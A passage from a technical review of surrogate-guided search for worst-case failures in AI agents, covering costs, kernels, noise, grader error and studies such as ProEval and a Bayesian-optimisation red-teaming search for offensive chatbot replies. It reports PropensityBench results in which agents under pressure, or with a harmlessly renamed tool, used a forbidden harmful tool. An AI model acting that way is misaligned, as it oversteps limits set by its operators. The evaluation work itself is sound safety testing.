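The cost of a run varies widely. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a test in which one language model plays a customer and another grades the conversation. Running 108 scenarios costs $0.17, or about $0.0016 each, excluding the cost of the agent itself.

Evaluating agents that use tools over many steps costs far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project paid about $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs, or about $1.84 each. The costs listed in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) for three leading models on five benchmarks range from $0.74 to $12.48 per task. Hugging Face puts the cost of each attempt at PaperBench, where an agent tries to reproduce a machine-learning paper, at about $400 plus $66 for grading.

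At $1.84 per bill, one batch of 50 bills for the payment agent would cost $92. The tester's 60 runs would cost about $5,500, and the grid of 400,000 runs would cost about $37 million.

The surrogate takes little computing by comparison. On the test function with three inputs, the search by Kyger and colleagues took about six seconds per added run with an ordinary Gaussian process. The engineer's time costs more. If setting up the search takes three days at $800 a day, the search must need fewer runs than a simpler method to recover that $2,400.

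| Type of run | Cost per run | Runs the search must save |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated chat | $0.0016 | 1.5 million |
| Average agent task | $1.84 | 1,300 |
| Payment agent, 50 bills | $92 | 26 |
| Reproducing a paper | $466 | 5 |

For the chat test, the tester should run more scenarios rather than fit a surrogate. For the payment agent, a surrogate could plausibly save enough runs to be worth fitting, since 50 adaptive runs matched 100 evenly spread ones in the sphere-packing test described earlier.

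Using a surrogate also slows testing, because the program must wait for each result before choosing the next run. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which had agents convert neuroscience data, reports median times of 25 to 66 minutes per run. At 45 minutes each, 40 adaptive runs in sequence take 30 hours. A tester with enough computing capacity could instead start 60 evenly spread runs together and finish within about an hour. Choosing several runs per round would save some of this time. Gramacy and colleagues suggest ruling out the triangles next to each chosen candidate, so that the runs in a round are spread out.

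Shorter runs also save money, but they can change what a run measures. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated network attack that no tested model could complete with a budget below 30 million tokens (the small units of text that models read and write). At the prices in *TraceBench* (2026), 30 million input tokens for GPT-5.5 cost $15 if the provider has them all stored from earlier steps and $150 if it has none. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would be much cheaper, but every tested model would appear unable to carry out the attack.

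Shi and colleagues instead stop a run once a classifier is confident of the result. This cut the agents' steps by 13% to 26%, and the predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time. That is accurate enough to rank agents, but a tester could not distinguish a failure that happens in 2% of runs from the classifier's mistakes.

A surrogate is also unnecessary when there are few conditions. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents would wait for a reward or take it early, under all 64 combinations of four factors, such as the agent's assigned age and whether it could see what other agents did. Its 84,540 runs across eight models gave about 165 runs per combination for each model. An evaluator can read the worst combination directly from results like these.

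### Numbers and ordered levels

A surrogate needs a distance between any two sets of conditions. What distance means depends on the kind of condition.

| Kind of condition | Example | Distance | Suitable kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Tool error rate, context length | Difference, sometimes on a log scale | Matérn, with its own length scale |
| Ordered level | Pressure, permissions | Difference between estimated positions on a line | Matérn, applied to those positions |
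| Category | Language, agent software | Same or different | 1 if the same, ρ if different |
| Free text | Instructions, messages | Distance between numerical summaries of the texts | Matérn on a few features, or the category kernel for a fixed list of texts |

Numeric conditions fit the profile method best because they have natural limits. A tool error rate cannot exceed 100%, and a conversation cannot be longer than the model's context window. They also affect results. Jiang and Tang (2026) had agents plan trips under constraints in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*. Extending the task from the usual 10–20 steps to more than 50 lowered the share of constraints the agents met, and so did adding random tool errors.

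A surrogate with a single length scale will probably fit better if the token budget is on a logarithmic scale rather than a linear one. AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software tasks by about 25%. If the budget can range from 1 million to 50 million, that increase covers 18% of the range on a linear scale but 59% on a logarithmic one.

The token budget would also be a control setting that takes unusually few runs to test. If the agent doesn't know its limit, the tester can see from one long run whether the agent had already succeeded at each smaller budget, without a separate run for each value of c.

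Ordered levels are harder, because the steps between them may not be equal. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) gives agents no, moderate or high incentive to manipulate others. A program could place "none" at 0 and "high" at 1, estimate from the results where "moderate" falls between them, and then use an ordinary kernel. Three levels leave only one position to estimate, but 12 levels leave ten, which is too many for 60 runs.

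A measurable quantity is better where one exists. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) grades several kinds of pressure on an agent, including deadlines that shrink from more than six months to less than an hour. The logarithm of the hours remaining could replace the deadline levels.

In the experiment, agents had a safe tool that always returned an error and a forbidden, harmful tool that worked, and they received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. By the highest pressure level, agents had used the harmful tool in 46.9% of scenarios, averaged over the models. OpenAI's o3, one of the most cautious models, used it in about 2.2% of scenarios without any pressure.

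These results show that pressure matters, but a surrogate could not use them as a function of the pressure level. Each conversation continued from one level to the next, so an agent at level 12 had already received 11 other messages. The score also counts any use of the harmful tool up to that point, so it cannot fall as the level rises. To measure the effect of level 12 alone, a tester would have to start a new conversation at that level.

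### Categories

Some conditions have no order at all. An agent might work in English, Hindi or Swahili, or within one of several *scaffolds*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The simplest kernel multiplies the correlation for the numeric inputs by ρ, a number between 0 and 1, whenever the categories differ:

k((x, a), (x′, a′)) = k(x, x′) if a = a′, and ρ k(x, x′) if a ≠ a′.

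Suppose the payment agent returns a margin of −0.6 in one scaffold, the surrogate's prior mean is 0.3, and ρ is 0.6. The prediction for a different scaffold under the same numeric conditions is 0.3 + 0.6 × (−0.6 − 0.3) = −0.24. The standard deviation of that prediction is 80% of its original value, so the failure is a useful warning, but the tester still needs to run the second scaffold.

This kernel treats all pairs of categories as equally similar. Giving each pair its own correlation is more realistic but needs more data, since five languages already form ten pairs.

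Small differences between categories can greatly change a model's behaviour. When Sehwag and colleagues replaced the harmful tool's alarming name with a harmless one, OpenAI's o4-mini used the tool in 59.3% of scenarios instead of 15.8%, even though the tool's description and the warnings against it stayed the same. A tester who left the name out of the inputs could badly underestimate the worst case.

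Tricands cannot handle categories such as language, because no point lies halfway between English and Hindi and neither is at an edge. The program can instead build tricands from the numeric conditions and copy them to every category, as Kyger and colleagues do for every control setting. With four scaffolds and 50 control settings, the payment agent's limit of 15,000 candidates would allow 75 sets of numeric conditions for each combination of scaffold and control setting.

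### Free text

The wording of a prompt can change a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same. Sclar, Choi and colleagues gave an influential early demonstration in 2023 with FormatSpread, a method that searches over prompt formats that differ in details such as spacing and punctuation. It uses a bandit algorithm, which gives more test questions to the formats that look most promising. On one task, the choice of format changed a Llama 2 model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points.

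More recent models are still sensitive to wording. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and rewrote each one in six ways meant to preserve the task. Qwen3-32B answered about 8% of the rewrites incorrectly, and Gemma 4 31B about 7%.

A surrogate could handle this sensitivity if texts similar to one that caused a failure were likely to cause failures too. To measure similarity, the tester can use a language model to convert each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. But Hu and colleagues' results suggest that failures can depend on details that have little to do with meaning. They also tested Qwen with the answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure in at least one order, 28 did so in only one,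 and none did so in all four.

They also found that whether a rewrite changes the answer depends on both how far and in which direction it moves the model's internal state, and that the harmful direction varies by question. A single number for how different a prompt is from the original would therefore be a poor input for a surrogate. These were multiple-choice questions, and an agent that can correct itself over many steps may be less erratic.

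With a small budget, it seems better to describe a text with a few ratings. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) does this for multi-agent systems, grading their inputs on contradiction, overload, ambiguity and inconsistency over time. It then fits a polynomial to the results, with terms for interactions between the stresses and for random noise. The payment agent's urgency score works the same way.

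Ratings leave out much of the text, so two messages that both rate 8 for urgency may produce different margins. The surrogate can only treat that difference as noise. The tester should therefore write several messages for each rating and pick one at random for each run. If the exact wording matters, as it might for a company choosing between ten possible instructions, the tester can treat each text as a category instead.

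### Candidates in many dimensions

Tricands work poorly with embeddings because a triangulation in d dimensions needs at least d + 1 tested points to form a single cell. If the tester compresses the embeddings to 16 numbers, the first cell takes 17 runs and provides one interior candidate. A raw embedding often has more than a thousand numbers, so the budget would run out long before the first cell formed. The Voronoi candidates of Wycoff and colleagues avoid this limit because they need no triangulation.

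Edges also stop being useful as the number of inputs, d, grows. If each input runs from 0 to 1, the share of the space within 0.1 of some edge is 1 − 0.8ᵈ, while the share near a corner, where every input is within 0.1 of a limit, is 0.2ᵈ.

| Inputs | Runs needed for one cell | Share near an edge | Share near a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 36% | 1 in 25 |
| 6 | 7 | 74% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 16 | 17 | 97% | 1 in 150 billion |

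Favouring candidates near an edge focuses the search on about a third of the space when there are two inputs, but excludes only 3% of the space when there are 16. Corners are still distinctive with 16 inputs, but there are 65,536 of them.

A more basic problem, which Voronoi candidates share, is that a point between two embeddings may not correspond to any sentence. The program might calculate that the most informative run lies halfway between "Please pay this by Friday" and "The supplier has threatened to sue", but the tester would have no message to send.

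The solution is to choose candidates from real texts. The tester could write or generate 500 messages, compute their embeddings, and use the acquisition rule to choose among them. The rest of the profile method works as before, because the tester can take posterior draws over any finite list of candidates. The search then finds the worst message on the list, which may be much milder than the worst someone could write.

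A similar problem arises when values must be whole numbers. Gramacy and colleagues rounded each chosen stock level to the nearest whole number in their inventory test. The same approach works for the payment agent's confirmation limit because a valid value is always nearby. It may work less well for messages represented as points in an embedding space, since the nearest real message may be far from the chosen point.

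### Testing the worst corner first

Before using a surrogate, the tester should try the harshest conditions directly. If each nuisance condition can only make the payment agent worse, the lowest margin at every control setting is at 30% tool errors, 200 messages and an urgency of 10:

W(c) = g(c, 30%, 200, 10).

If repeated runs also give the same result, one run at each of the 50 control settings would give the exact worst-case curve, leaving ten runs from the budget of 60. Running only ten well-spaced settings and fitting a surrogate with c as its only input might be enough. For categorical conditions, the tester would repeat this for each category.

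Some evidence suggests that agents get worse under stress. Jiang and Tang found that long tasks and unreliable tools each reduced compliance, and Sehwag and colleagues found that all six of their kinds of pressure increased misuse. But Jiang and Tang's first study compared only ordinary conditions with stressful ones, and Sehwag and colleagues' score cannot fall as pressure rises. Neither result shows that each increase in stress makes agents worse, or that the most extreme combination of stresses is always the worst.

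The worst margin may be in the middle of the range rather than at the corner. For example, if 30% of tool calls fail, the payment agent may give up and pay nothing, which loses no money. At 15%, it may keep going and pay some bills twice, and a test at 30% alone would miss this.

The tester can check for this with a few runs. At c = 25, for example, they could run the harshest corner, then repeat it three times, each time with a different condition reduced to half its maximum. If all three milder runs have clearly higher margins, the corner is probably a good guide, though three runs can't rule out a failure elsewhere. If any has a clearly lower margin, the assumption is false and searching the interior is worth the extra runs.

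The corner is also a useful benchmark for a search. Comparing a surrogate only with random runs can make it look better than it is, because random runs rarely combine several extreme conditions. If a search uses 60 runs and finds nothing worse than the corner, a single run at the corner would have found a failure at least as bad.

### Results that change from run to run

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a small difference early in a task can lead an agent to a different result. Hugging Face cites τ-bench, a customer-service test on which an agent's success rate fell from 60% for a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row.

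The drop also shows that randomness varies between tasks. If every task had a 60% chance of success, independently on each attempt, only 0.6⁸ = 1.7% of tasks would succeed eight times in a row. The actual 25% suggests that agents complete some tasks almost every time and are unpredictable on others. A surrogate that assumes the same noise everywhere will be too uncertain in some places and too confident in others.

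If an agent fails with probability p and the tester makes r independent runs under the same conditions, the standard error of the observed failure rate is

√(p(1 − p)/r).

With p = 0.1, this is 0.30 for one run, 0.11 for eight and 0.04 for 50.

Each run of the payment agent already averages over 50 bills, but that average may still be noisy if losses are rare and large. Suppose that under some conditions half the bills each lose $200, so the average loss is $100 and the true margin is zero. The standard error of the margin from one batch is about 0.14. If 2% of the bills each lose $5,000 instead, the average loss is still $100, but the standard error is 0.99. In 36% of batches no bill loses money (0.98⁵⁰), and the agent gets a perfect margin of 1. Bringing the standard error down to 0.14 would take 49 batches, most of the budget.

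Both calculations assume that the bills are independent, but bills in the same session share a history. If the results of any two bills in a batch of 50 have a correlation of 0.1, the batch is only as informative as 50/(1 + 49 × 0.1) ≈ 8.5 independent bills.

The usual remedy is to add a noise term to the surrogate. Let v be the variance of a single run, rᵢ the number of runs at the i-th tested point, and yᵢ the average of their results. The formulas for the posterior mean and variance stay the same, except that K + D replaces K, where D is the diagonal matrix with entries v/(σ²rᵢ).

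Suppose the prior mean is 0, σ is 0.5, and a single run has a noise variance of 0.09. If one run gives a margin of −0.6, the surrogate without a noise term predicts exactly −0.6, while the surrogate with one predicts −0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.26. If four runs average −0.6, the second surrogate predicts −0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.14.

Gramacy and colleagues used a surrogate of this kind for the inventory simulator and let the noise level vary with the inputs. They needed 300 runs for eight inputs because separating real differences from noise took so much data. They also judged each tested point by the surrogate's prediction instead of the observed result. A failure search should do the same, because the lowest observed margin may partly reflect bad luck. In profile expected improvement, the lowest prediction at any tested point could replace y_min.

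### Repeats or new conditions

Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would have raised the project's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. With a fixed budget, each repeat takes the place of a run that could have tested new conditions.

Trying new conditions is better than repeating old ones for finding a first failure. Suppose a tenth of the possible conditions make the agent fail half the time, and the rest never do. If the tester runs 60 random sets of conditions once each, the chance of seeing no failure is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If the tester runs 12 sets five times each, that chance is 29%, because all 12 sets could easily fall outside the bad tenth.

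Once a failure appears, repeating the test helps estimate how often it happens. Gramacy and colleagues recommend letting the program choose between new points and exact repeats. This requires adding the tested points to the tricands.

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, runs five trials for each of 213 ordinary scenarios, but only three for each of 90 scenarios under each of three kinds of disturbance. This gives good averages, because each average covers many scenarios, but it is weaker for finding the worst scenario. An agent that fails a scenario 30% of the time under some disturbance will pass all three trials about a third of the time.

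Noise also makes it necessary to decide what the worst case means. W(c) could be the lowest average margin over all the nuisance conditions, which makes sense if losses add up over many sessions. If a single failure would be a disaster, an average can be misleading, because an agent with an average margin of 0.5 may still fail in one run out of 20. The tester should then estimate the highest probability of failure at each control setting,

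Q(c) = max over u of q(c, u),

where q(c, u) is the probability that a run fails.

### Pass-fail scores and graded margins

Many AI evaluations only record whether the agent passed. An ordinary Gaussian process is a poor model for such results, since it can predict values below 0 or above 1 and assumes that noise follows a normal distribution. A classification model, like the one that Moss and colleagues used, works better. It sets the probability of failure to

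q(c, u) = Φ(h(c, u)),

where h is a Gaussian process, and treats the number of failures in r runs as r tosses of a coin that lands on "fail" with probability q. The exact posterior no longer has a simple formula, so the program has to approximate it. It can then draw h at the candidates, convert each draw to probabilities and keep the highest one at each control setting, much as the profile method keeps the lowest margin.

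A graded margin usually contains more information. Suppose that margins under some conditions follow a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, and the tester wants to estimate the mean. If the mean is z standard deviations above the failure threshold, one pass-fail result is worth

φ(z)² / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))]

of a graded one. This is 0.64 when passes and failures are equally likely, and 0.12 when the agent passes 98% of the time. In the second case, one graded result is worth more than eight pass-fail results. The advantage is greatest where failures are rare, which is also where testers most need help finding them.

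This only works if near misses predict failures. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that they do. For each question that Qwen originally answered correctly, they measured how strongly the model preferred the right answer to its second choice. Qwen was more likely to fail a rewritten question when that preference was weaker. This measure alone would rank a randomly chosen failing rewrite as riskier than a randomly chosen passing one about 87% of the time.

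Agent evaluations can often produce a graded score from information they already record. Sehwag and colleagues record the pressure level at which an agent first uses the harmful tool, and how many times it tries the safe tool first. For the payment agent, the tester could count the bills it paid without checking the account number. If unchecked payments are common and large losses are rare, this count will be much less noisy than the money lost, and it may show which conditions are becoming dangerous before any money is lost. The count would be misleading if the worst losses came from bills the agent had checked, so the tester should record the losses as well.

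The score must also penalise failures to do the task. Hugging Face notes that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench. With the margin used so far, a payment agent that paid no bills would get a perfect score of 1. Confirmation limits that stop the agent from working would then look best on the worst-case curve. Adding a penalty for each unpaid bill would correct this.

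### When the grader is wrong

A grader's mistakes can look like failures of the agent. If the true failure rate is p, and the grader wrongly fails a share f of good runs and misses a share b of bad ones, the reported failure rate is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the agent fails 1% of the time, and the grader marks 5% of successful runs as failures and misses 10% of real failures. The reported failure rate is then 5.9%, and about 85% of the reported failures are false. Repeating the runs makes the reported rate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 1%.

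A failure search makes this worse because it seeks out low scores, whatever their cause. If the grader misreads very long conversations, the surrogate will predict low scores for them, and the search will run more of them. Faults in the test software can mislead the search in the same way. Hugging Face reports that such errors occurred in roughly 40% of runs on two agent benchmarks. The program should exclude runs in which the test itself broke, unless such breakdowns are part of what is being tested.

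Better graders can be expensive. Using OpenAI's o1 to grade PaperBench would have cost about $830 per paper, roughly twice as much as the attempt itself, instead of $66. It may be cheaper to use a less expensive grader during the search and have a person check the runs that matter most. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* estimates that a person needs 15 minutes per scenario, at a cost of $5. At that rate, reviewing ten reported failures would cost about $50, less than one more batch of the payment agent's bills. The tester should also review a few runs graded as passes from the conditions that the surrogate predicts are most dangerous, because if the grader misses real failures there, the search will move away from them.

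## Tests of surrogate-guided search on AI systems

The studies in this section test methods related to profile Bayesian optimisation, but not the method itself. These related methods use earlier results to choose what to try next. Most of the studies count failures instead of measuring the worst one. The studies still show whether a surrogate can learn where an AI system fails, and how much this depends on the inputs, the budget and the information the surrogate starts with.

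### Searching a large pool of messages

The earliest of these studies is now mainly of historical interest. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) searched for messages that made chatbots give offensive replies. ("Red teaming" means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) Each search could send 5,000 to 20,000 messages from a pool of between 63,000 and a million. A classifier scored every reply from −1 to 1, with offensive replies scoring above zero, so reversing the sign gives a safety margin.

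The surrogate was a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel over embeddings of the messages. The acquisition rule was expected improvement with two changes. The program subtracted a penalty from a message's score if its wording overlapped with failures already found. It also capped the best result so far at zero, the failure threshold. Without the cap, one very offensive reply would raise the best result so high that few other messages could beat it, and the search would pass over messages likely to produce ordinary failures.

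The table shows the percentage of messages that produced an offensive reply from BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot from 2020. Each search used 20,000 messages. The third method uses no surrogate and sends the messages from the pool that are themselves most offensive.

| Pool | Random | Surrogate | Most offensive first | Surrogate with word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 39.1 |
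| Written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2 | 11.4 | 41.5 | 70.8 |
| ConvAI2 dialogues | 1.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 44.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 41.3 |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue | 25.2 | 50.2 | 57.2 | 65.2 |

The surrogate beat random choice on every pool, and some of the low percentages understate its success. About 2.8% of the 63,000 messages in the Empathetic Dialogues pool, or 1,760, produce failures, so a search of 20,000 unedited messages could score at most 8.8%. The surrogate found about 80% of these failures, while random choice found 32%.

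However, simple sorting beat the surrogate on three of the five pools. When Lee and colleagues gave the surrogate the messages' own offensiveness scores as an extra input, it matched or beat sorting on all five, but the margin was less than one percentage point on three. Sorting is a simple baseline here, like the harshest-corner test described earlier for the payment agent.

The version with word edits is the closest published match to the profile step. It uses two Gaussian processes. The program chooses a message using the first, which predicts the most offensive reply that any allowed edit of each message in the pool could produce. It then chooses the edit using the second, which predicts the result of each edited message. The message is like a control setting, and the edit is like the nuisance conditions.

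The first Gaussian process learns this worst case crudely, though. Its training data usually contain the result of only one edit per message, which is treated as the worst that any edit could do. If a different edit would have been worse, the training value is too mild. Kyger and colleagues avoid this error by modelling the individual results and taking the minimum over many candidates. Lee and colleagues had no reason to check whether the predicted worst cases were accurate, because their aim was to collect varied failures.

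All the models tested date from 2022 or earlier, including GPT-3, two chatbots based on GPT-3.5 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Even the smallest budget, 5,000 messages, is more than 80 times the payment agent's 60 runs. The study is good evidence that a Gaussian process can learn from embedded text when results are plentiful, but it provides little evidence about a search with a small budget.

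### A prior learned from other models

A small search needs better information at the start. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, take it from the results of other models on the same questions. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, scores a failed question as 1 and a passed one as 0. The surrogate's prior mean for a question is the share of earlier models that failed it. The prior covariance between questions j and l is

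k(j, l) = Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − ȳⱼ)(yᵢₗ − ȳₗ) / (N − 1),

where yᵢⱼ is the score of model i on question j, ȳⱼ is the average score on that question, and N is the number of earlier models.

For example, suppose that of five earlier models, models 1 and 2 failed questions A and B, models 3 and 4 failed question C, and model 5 passed all three. If a failure scores 1 and a pass scores 0, each question has a prior mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.3. The covariance is 0.3 between A and B, and −0.2 between A and C. A new model then fails A. With a noise variance of 0.1, the predicted score for B rises to 0.4 + (0.3/0.4) × 0.6 = 0.85, and the prediction for C falls to 0.4 − (0.2/0.4) × 0.6 = 0.10. After a single test, the new model seems to resemble models 1 and 2, and the surrogate's predictions reflect this without any comparison of the questions' wording.

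The same formula can cause the search to miss failures that first appear in the newest model. If all five earlier models passed a question, its prior mean and variance are both zero. The surrogate then predicts with no uncertainty that the new model will pass too, and no result on any other question can change this prediction. To find such failures, a tester would need to give every question some minimum uncertainty.

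For new questions, or where no earlier results exist, Huang and colleagues apply a Matérn kernel to text embeddings, which are either raw or first passed through a small neural network trained on earlier models' results. They used these embeddings in their tests of failure discovery.

### Finding failures in 100 tests

The ProEval rule for finding failures is a variant of the level-set rules described earlier. It considers only questions for which

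μ(x) + β s(x) ≥ λ,

where λ is the failure threshold, and among these it picks the one with the highest variance. With β = 0, a question qualifies if the surrogate gives it at least a 50% chance of failure. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three questions have predicted scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The rule picks the second. The first is a safer bet, but it is probably similar to a failure the search has already found.

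The main target was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Google had already released its successor, Gemini 3, when the paper appeared. Huang and colleagues repeated each 100-test search ten times. They used yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA benchmark, which need several steps of reasoning, and school maths problems from GSM8K. In some searches the program chose questions from a fixed list, and in others Gemini 3 Pro wrote new ones. The rows for guided searches here use raw embeddings.

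| Source of questions | Reasoning: tests that failed | Maths: tests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, random choice | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Fixed list, surrogate's choice | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| Generated without guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| Generated from random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| Generated from the surrogate's examples | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| Generated from the surrogate's examples, on a chosen topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

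On the fixed lists, the surrogate found about three times as many failures as random choice on reasoning and four times as many on maths. It found its first failure after three or four tests, while random choice took nine to 12. This is the best evidence so far that a surrogate can help find a language model's failures with about 100 tests. But on these lists the surrogate was compared only with random choice. The results of Lee and colleagues suggest that asking the questions most earlier models had failed, which needs no surrogate, might have done well too.

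For generated questions, the fairest comparison is between giving the generator random examples and giving it the surrogate's examples. The surrogate's examples led to far more failures on both tasks. The surrogate may not explain the whole difference, because the guided instructions for maths problems also told the generator to copy the examples' reasoning pattern, while the unguided instructions did not.

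Guided search can also find fewer failures than unguided generation, as the last row shows. In this variant, the program also chose a topic for each new question to make the failures more varied. It scored 26.0% on reasoning questions, compared with 30.3% for unguided generation. Its failures were much more varied, with a diversity score of 1.00 compared with 0.57, so they may include more distinct problems. The lower score also seems to be specific to Gemini 3 Pro. With five other models as the generator, the topic variant found 2.7 to 4 times as many failures on reasoning questions as unguided generation.

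Generated questions need correct reference answers too. Four co-authors solved 80 of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro's reference answers were right for 90% of them. Of the eight questions it got wrong, the target, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also answered seven incorrectly. It answered the eighth correctly, so the test would have counted a correct answer as a failure. Huang and colleagues conclude that the true failure rate is at least as high as the reported one, which seems too strong for such a small sample. One of the published maths failures also asks for the area left over around four square panels on a rug without giving the size of the panels.

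These experiments measure how many failures a search finds, not how bad the worst one is. Every failed question scores 1, so a small arithmetic error counts as much as a dangerous mistake. If the payment agent's tests recorded only passes and failures, a search like this could find 48 cases of slightly excessive losses and miss the conditions that cost the company the most.

### When the prior misleads

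Huang and colleagues also used the surrogate to estimate the share of a benchmark that a model fails. They tested only 1% of the questions, seven to 20 from each of nine datasets. The program picked the questions expected to most reduce uncertainty about this share, then estimated it by averaging the surrogate's predictions over the whole dataset.

The results depended heavily on the information the surrogate started with. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the version that used other models' scores was more accurate than random sampling on all nine datasets. On law questions, its error was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. But when the program used raw embeddings and chose the questions actively, it was less accurate than random sampling on seven of the nine datasets. On image questions, its error was 17.7 points, compared with 5.2 for random sampling.

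A variant of the raw-embedding method that started from a neutral prior mean of 0.5 beat random sampling on six of the nine. This suggests that the prior mean taken from other models contributed to the original method's poor performance. However, the comparison is hard to interpret because the paper describes identical raw-embedding results in another experiment as coming from a neutral prior. Each result for actively chosen questions also comes from a single search with very few questions, so luck may explain some of the differences.

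Estimates based on other models' scores can also be badly wrong. For Gemma 3 12B, an older model whose mistakes differed from those of most others, the estimated failure rate on maths problems was off by 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. Across all tests of which earlier models to learn from, poor choices increased the error by up to 100 times. To prevent this, ProEval groups models that make similar mistakes and gives no estimate if the target's group has fewer than three models.

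Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the estimate, but it needs results from a very large number of earlier models. With 15 earlier models, 1,603 questions, one test and 95% confidence, the bound allows an error of about 300 for a score that runs from 0 to 1. They acknowledge that the bound is loose and rely on the experiments.

They also tried a Gaussian process classifier, which in principle suits pass-fail results. Its errors were 16.5 points on StrategyQA and 5.2 on SVAMP, another set of maths problems, compared with 2.2 and 1.7 for an ordinary Gaussian process with tuned embeddings. The classifier may have done worse because it needs an approximate calculation. A tester with pass-fail data should probably try both.

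For the payment agent, the natural source of a prior is runs on earlier versions of the same agent. If the company tested five versions with 60 runs each, it already has results that would cost about $27,600 to reproduce. These could set the surrogate's prior mean, so the search begins where earlier versions failed. The tester should first check the prior with a few runs in conditions where it makes confident predictions, including some where it predicts a pass. If those predictions are wrong, a neutral prior and an evenly spread start are safer. Raising the surrogate's overall uncertainty would not be enough if its measure of similarity between conditions is also wrong.

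The 16 models in the ProEval study range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, so even the newest are about a year old. GPT-5 was among the stronger models tested with generated questions. One guided variant produced failures in 18.9% of its reasoning tests on GPT-5, compared with 5.1% for unguided generation. This is some evidence that guidance remains useful as failures become rarer, but the tasks were single questions, not long agent runs.

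### Failures that form a pattern

A surrogate can only help if some failures predict others. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) tested this by training image classifiers with known gaps. The classifiers had to name the digit and the colour in pictures of handwritten digits, with ten digits and ten colours making 100 combinations. One classifier never saw the digit 7 in training, another never saw cyan, and a third never saw ten combinations picked at random.

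A language-model agent chose which combination to test next, and a separate Gaussian process for each category modelled the failures. In some versions, the program ignored the agent's choice in a tenth of the steps and tested the combination that the Gaussian processes predicted was most likely to fail. The search found failures much faster when the missing examples shared a digit or a colour than when they were scattered.

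If the classifier fails on every 7, the failure rate is 100% for that digit and 0% for the others, so a few tests reveal the pattern. If ten failures are scattered at random, the failure rate for each digit and each colour is 10% on average, and neither surrogate has much to learn. A single surrogate for both categories would probably do little better, as with the small pockets of failure described earlier.

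The second test used AirTrack, a real system with no planted failures that detects other aircraft in camera images. The test conditions were three times of day, four levels of cloud, six backgrounds, four seasons and five kinds of weather, which make 1,440 combinations. GPT-4o created images for these conditions, and the program added recorded aircraft tracks. Letting the surrogates override the agent found failures faster than random overrides did, and found many more failures than using no overrides. On the 100 digit combinations, surrogate-guided and random overrides had performed about equally well, so the surrogates seem to help more when there are more combinations.

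Martin and colleagues also let the agent decide when to consult the surrogates, without any overrides. This did clearly worse than either kind of override. They suggest that the agent chose tests inconsistently and sometimes repeated old ones. They report most of their results as plotted curves, so the size of these differences is hard to judge. Another weakness is that AirTrack may have failed on some of the generated images because of flaws that real camera images do not have.

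For the payment agent, the equivalent of a missing digit would be a failure at every tool error rate above 20%, which a few runs could reveal. If the agent failed only for particular combinations of supplier, currency and wording, a 60-run search would do little better than random choice.

### Many inputs and few runs

Even when failures do form a pattern, a surrogate may have too many inputs to find it. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, tested this on driving software and robots. Their method pairs the expensive target with a cheap *proxy*, such as a robot with its simulator. A neural network trained on the target's results acts as the surrogate, and the proxy corrects its predictions:

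estimate = average of (ŷ − βp) over n nearby scenarios + average of βp over k more.

Here ŷ is the surrogate's predicted danger, p is the danger in the proxy, and β is larger when the two agree closely. For example, suppose β is 0.5, the surrogate's predictions average 0.5 at a few scenarios, and the proxy averages 0.6 there but 0.8 over a larger set of nearby scenarios. The estimate rises to 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.6 because the first few scenarios were milder in the proxy than those around them.

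The correction is only useful if the proxy and the surrogate are positively correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the proxy can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ². In the failure regions of the main driving task, ρ was about 0.15, so the reduction was at most 2%. Searches without the proxy found slightly more failures there (35% of runs, compared with 32% with the proxy), though these were less spread out. In a second driving task, on detecting vehicles in images, ρ was about 0.5, and 24% of runs failed with the proxy, compared with 14% in a search that used the same number of extra surrogate predictions instead.

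To choose runs, the program first keeps scenarios far from those already tested, or between groups of them. It then keeps those that the estimate predicts will fail, and picks a varied batch. The three tasks with the clearest budgets were these:

| Task | Inputs | Runs of the target | Repeats of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a car's route in simulated traffic | 384 | 170 | 4 |
| Grasping a can with a simulated robot arm | 19 | 70 | 3 |
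| Making a real four-legged robot follow speed commands | 3 | 30 | 2 |

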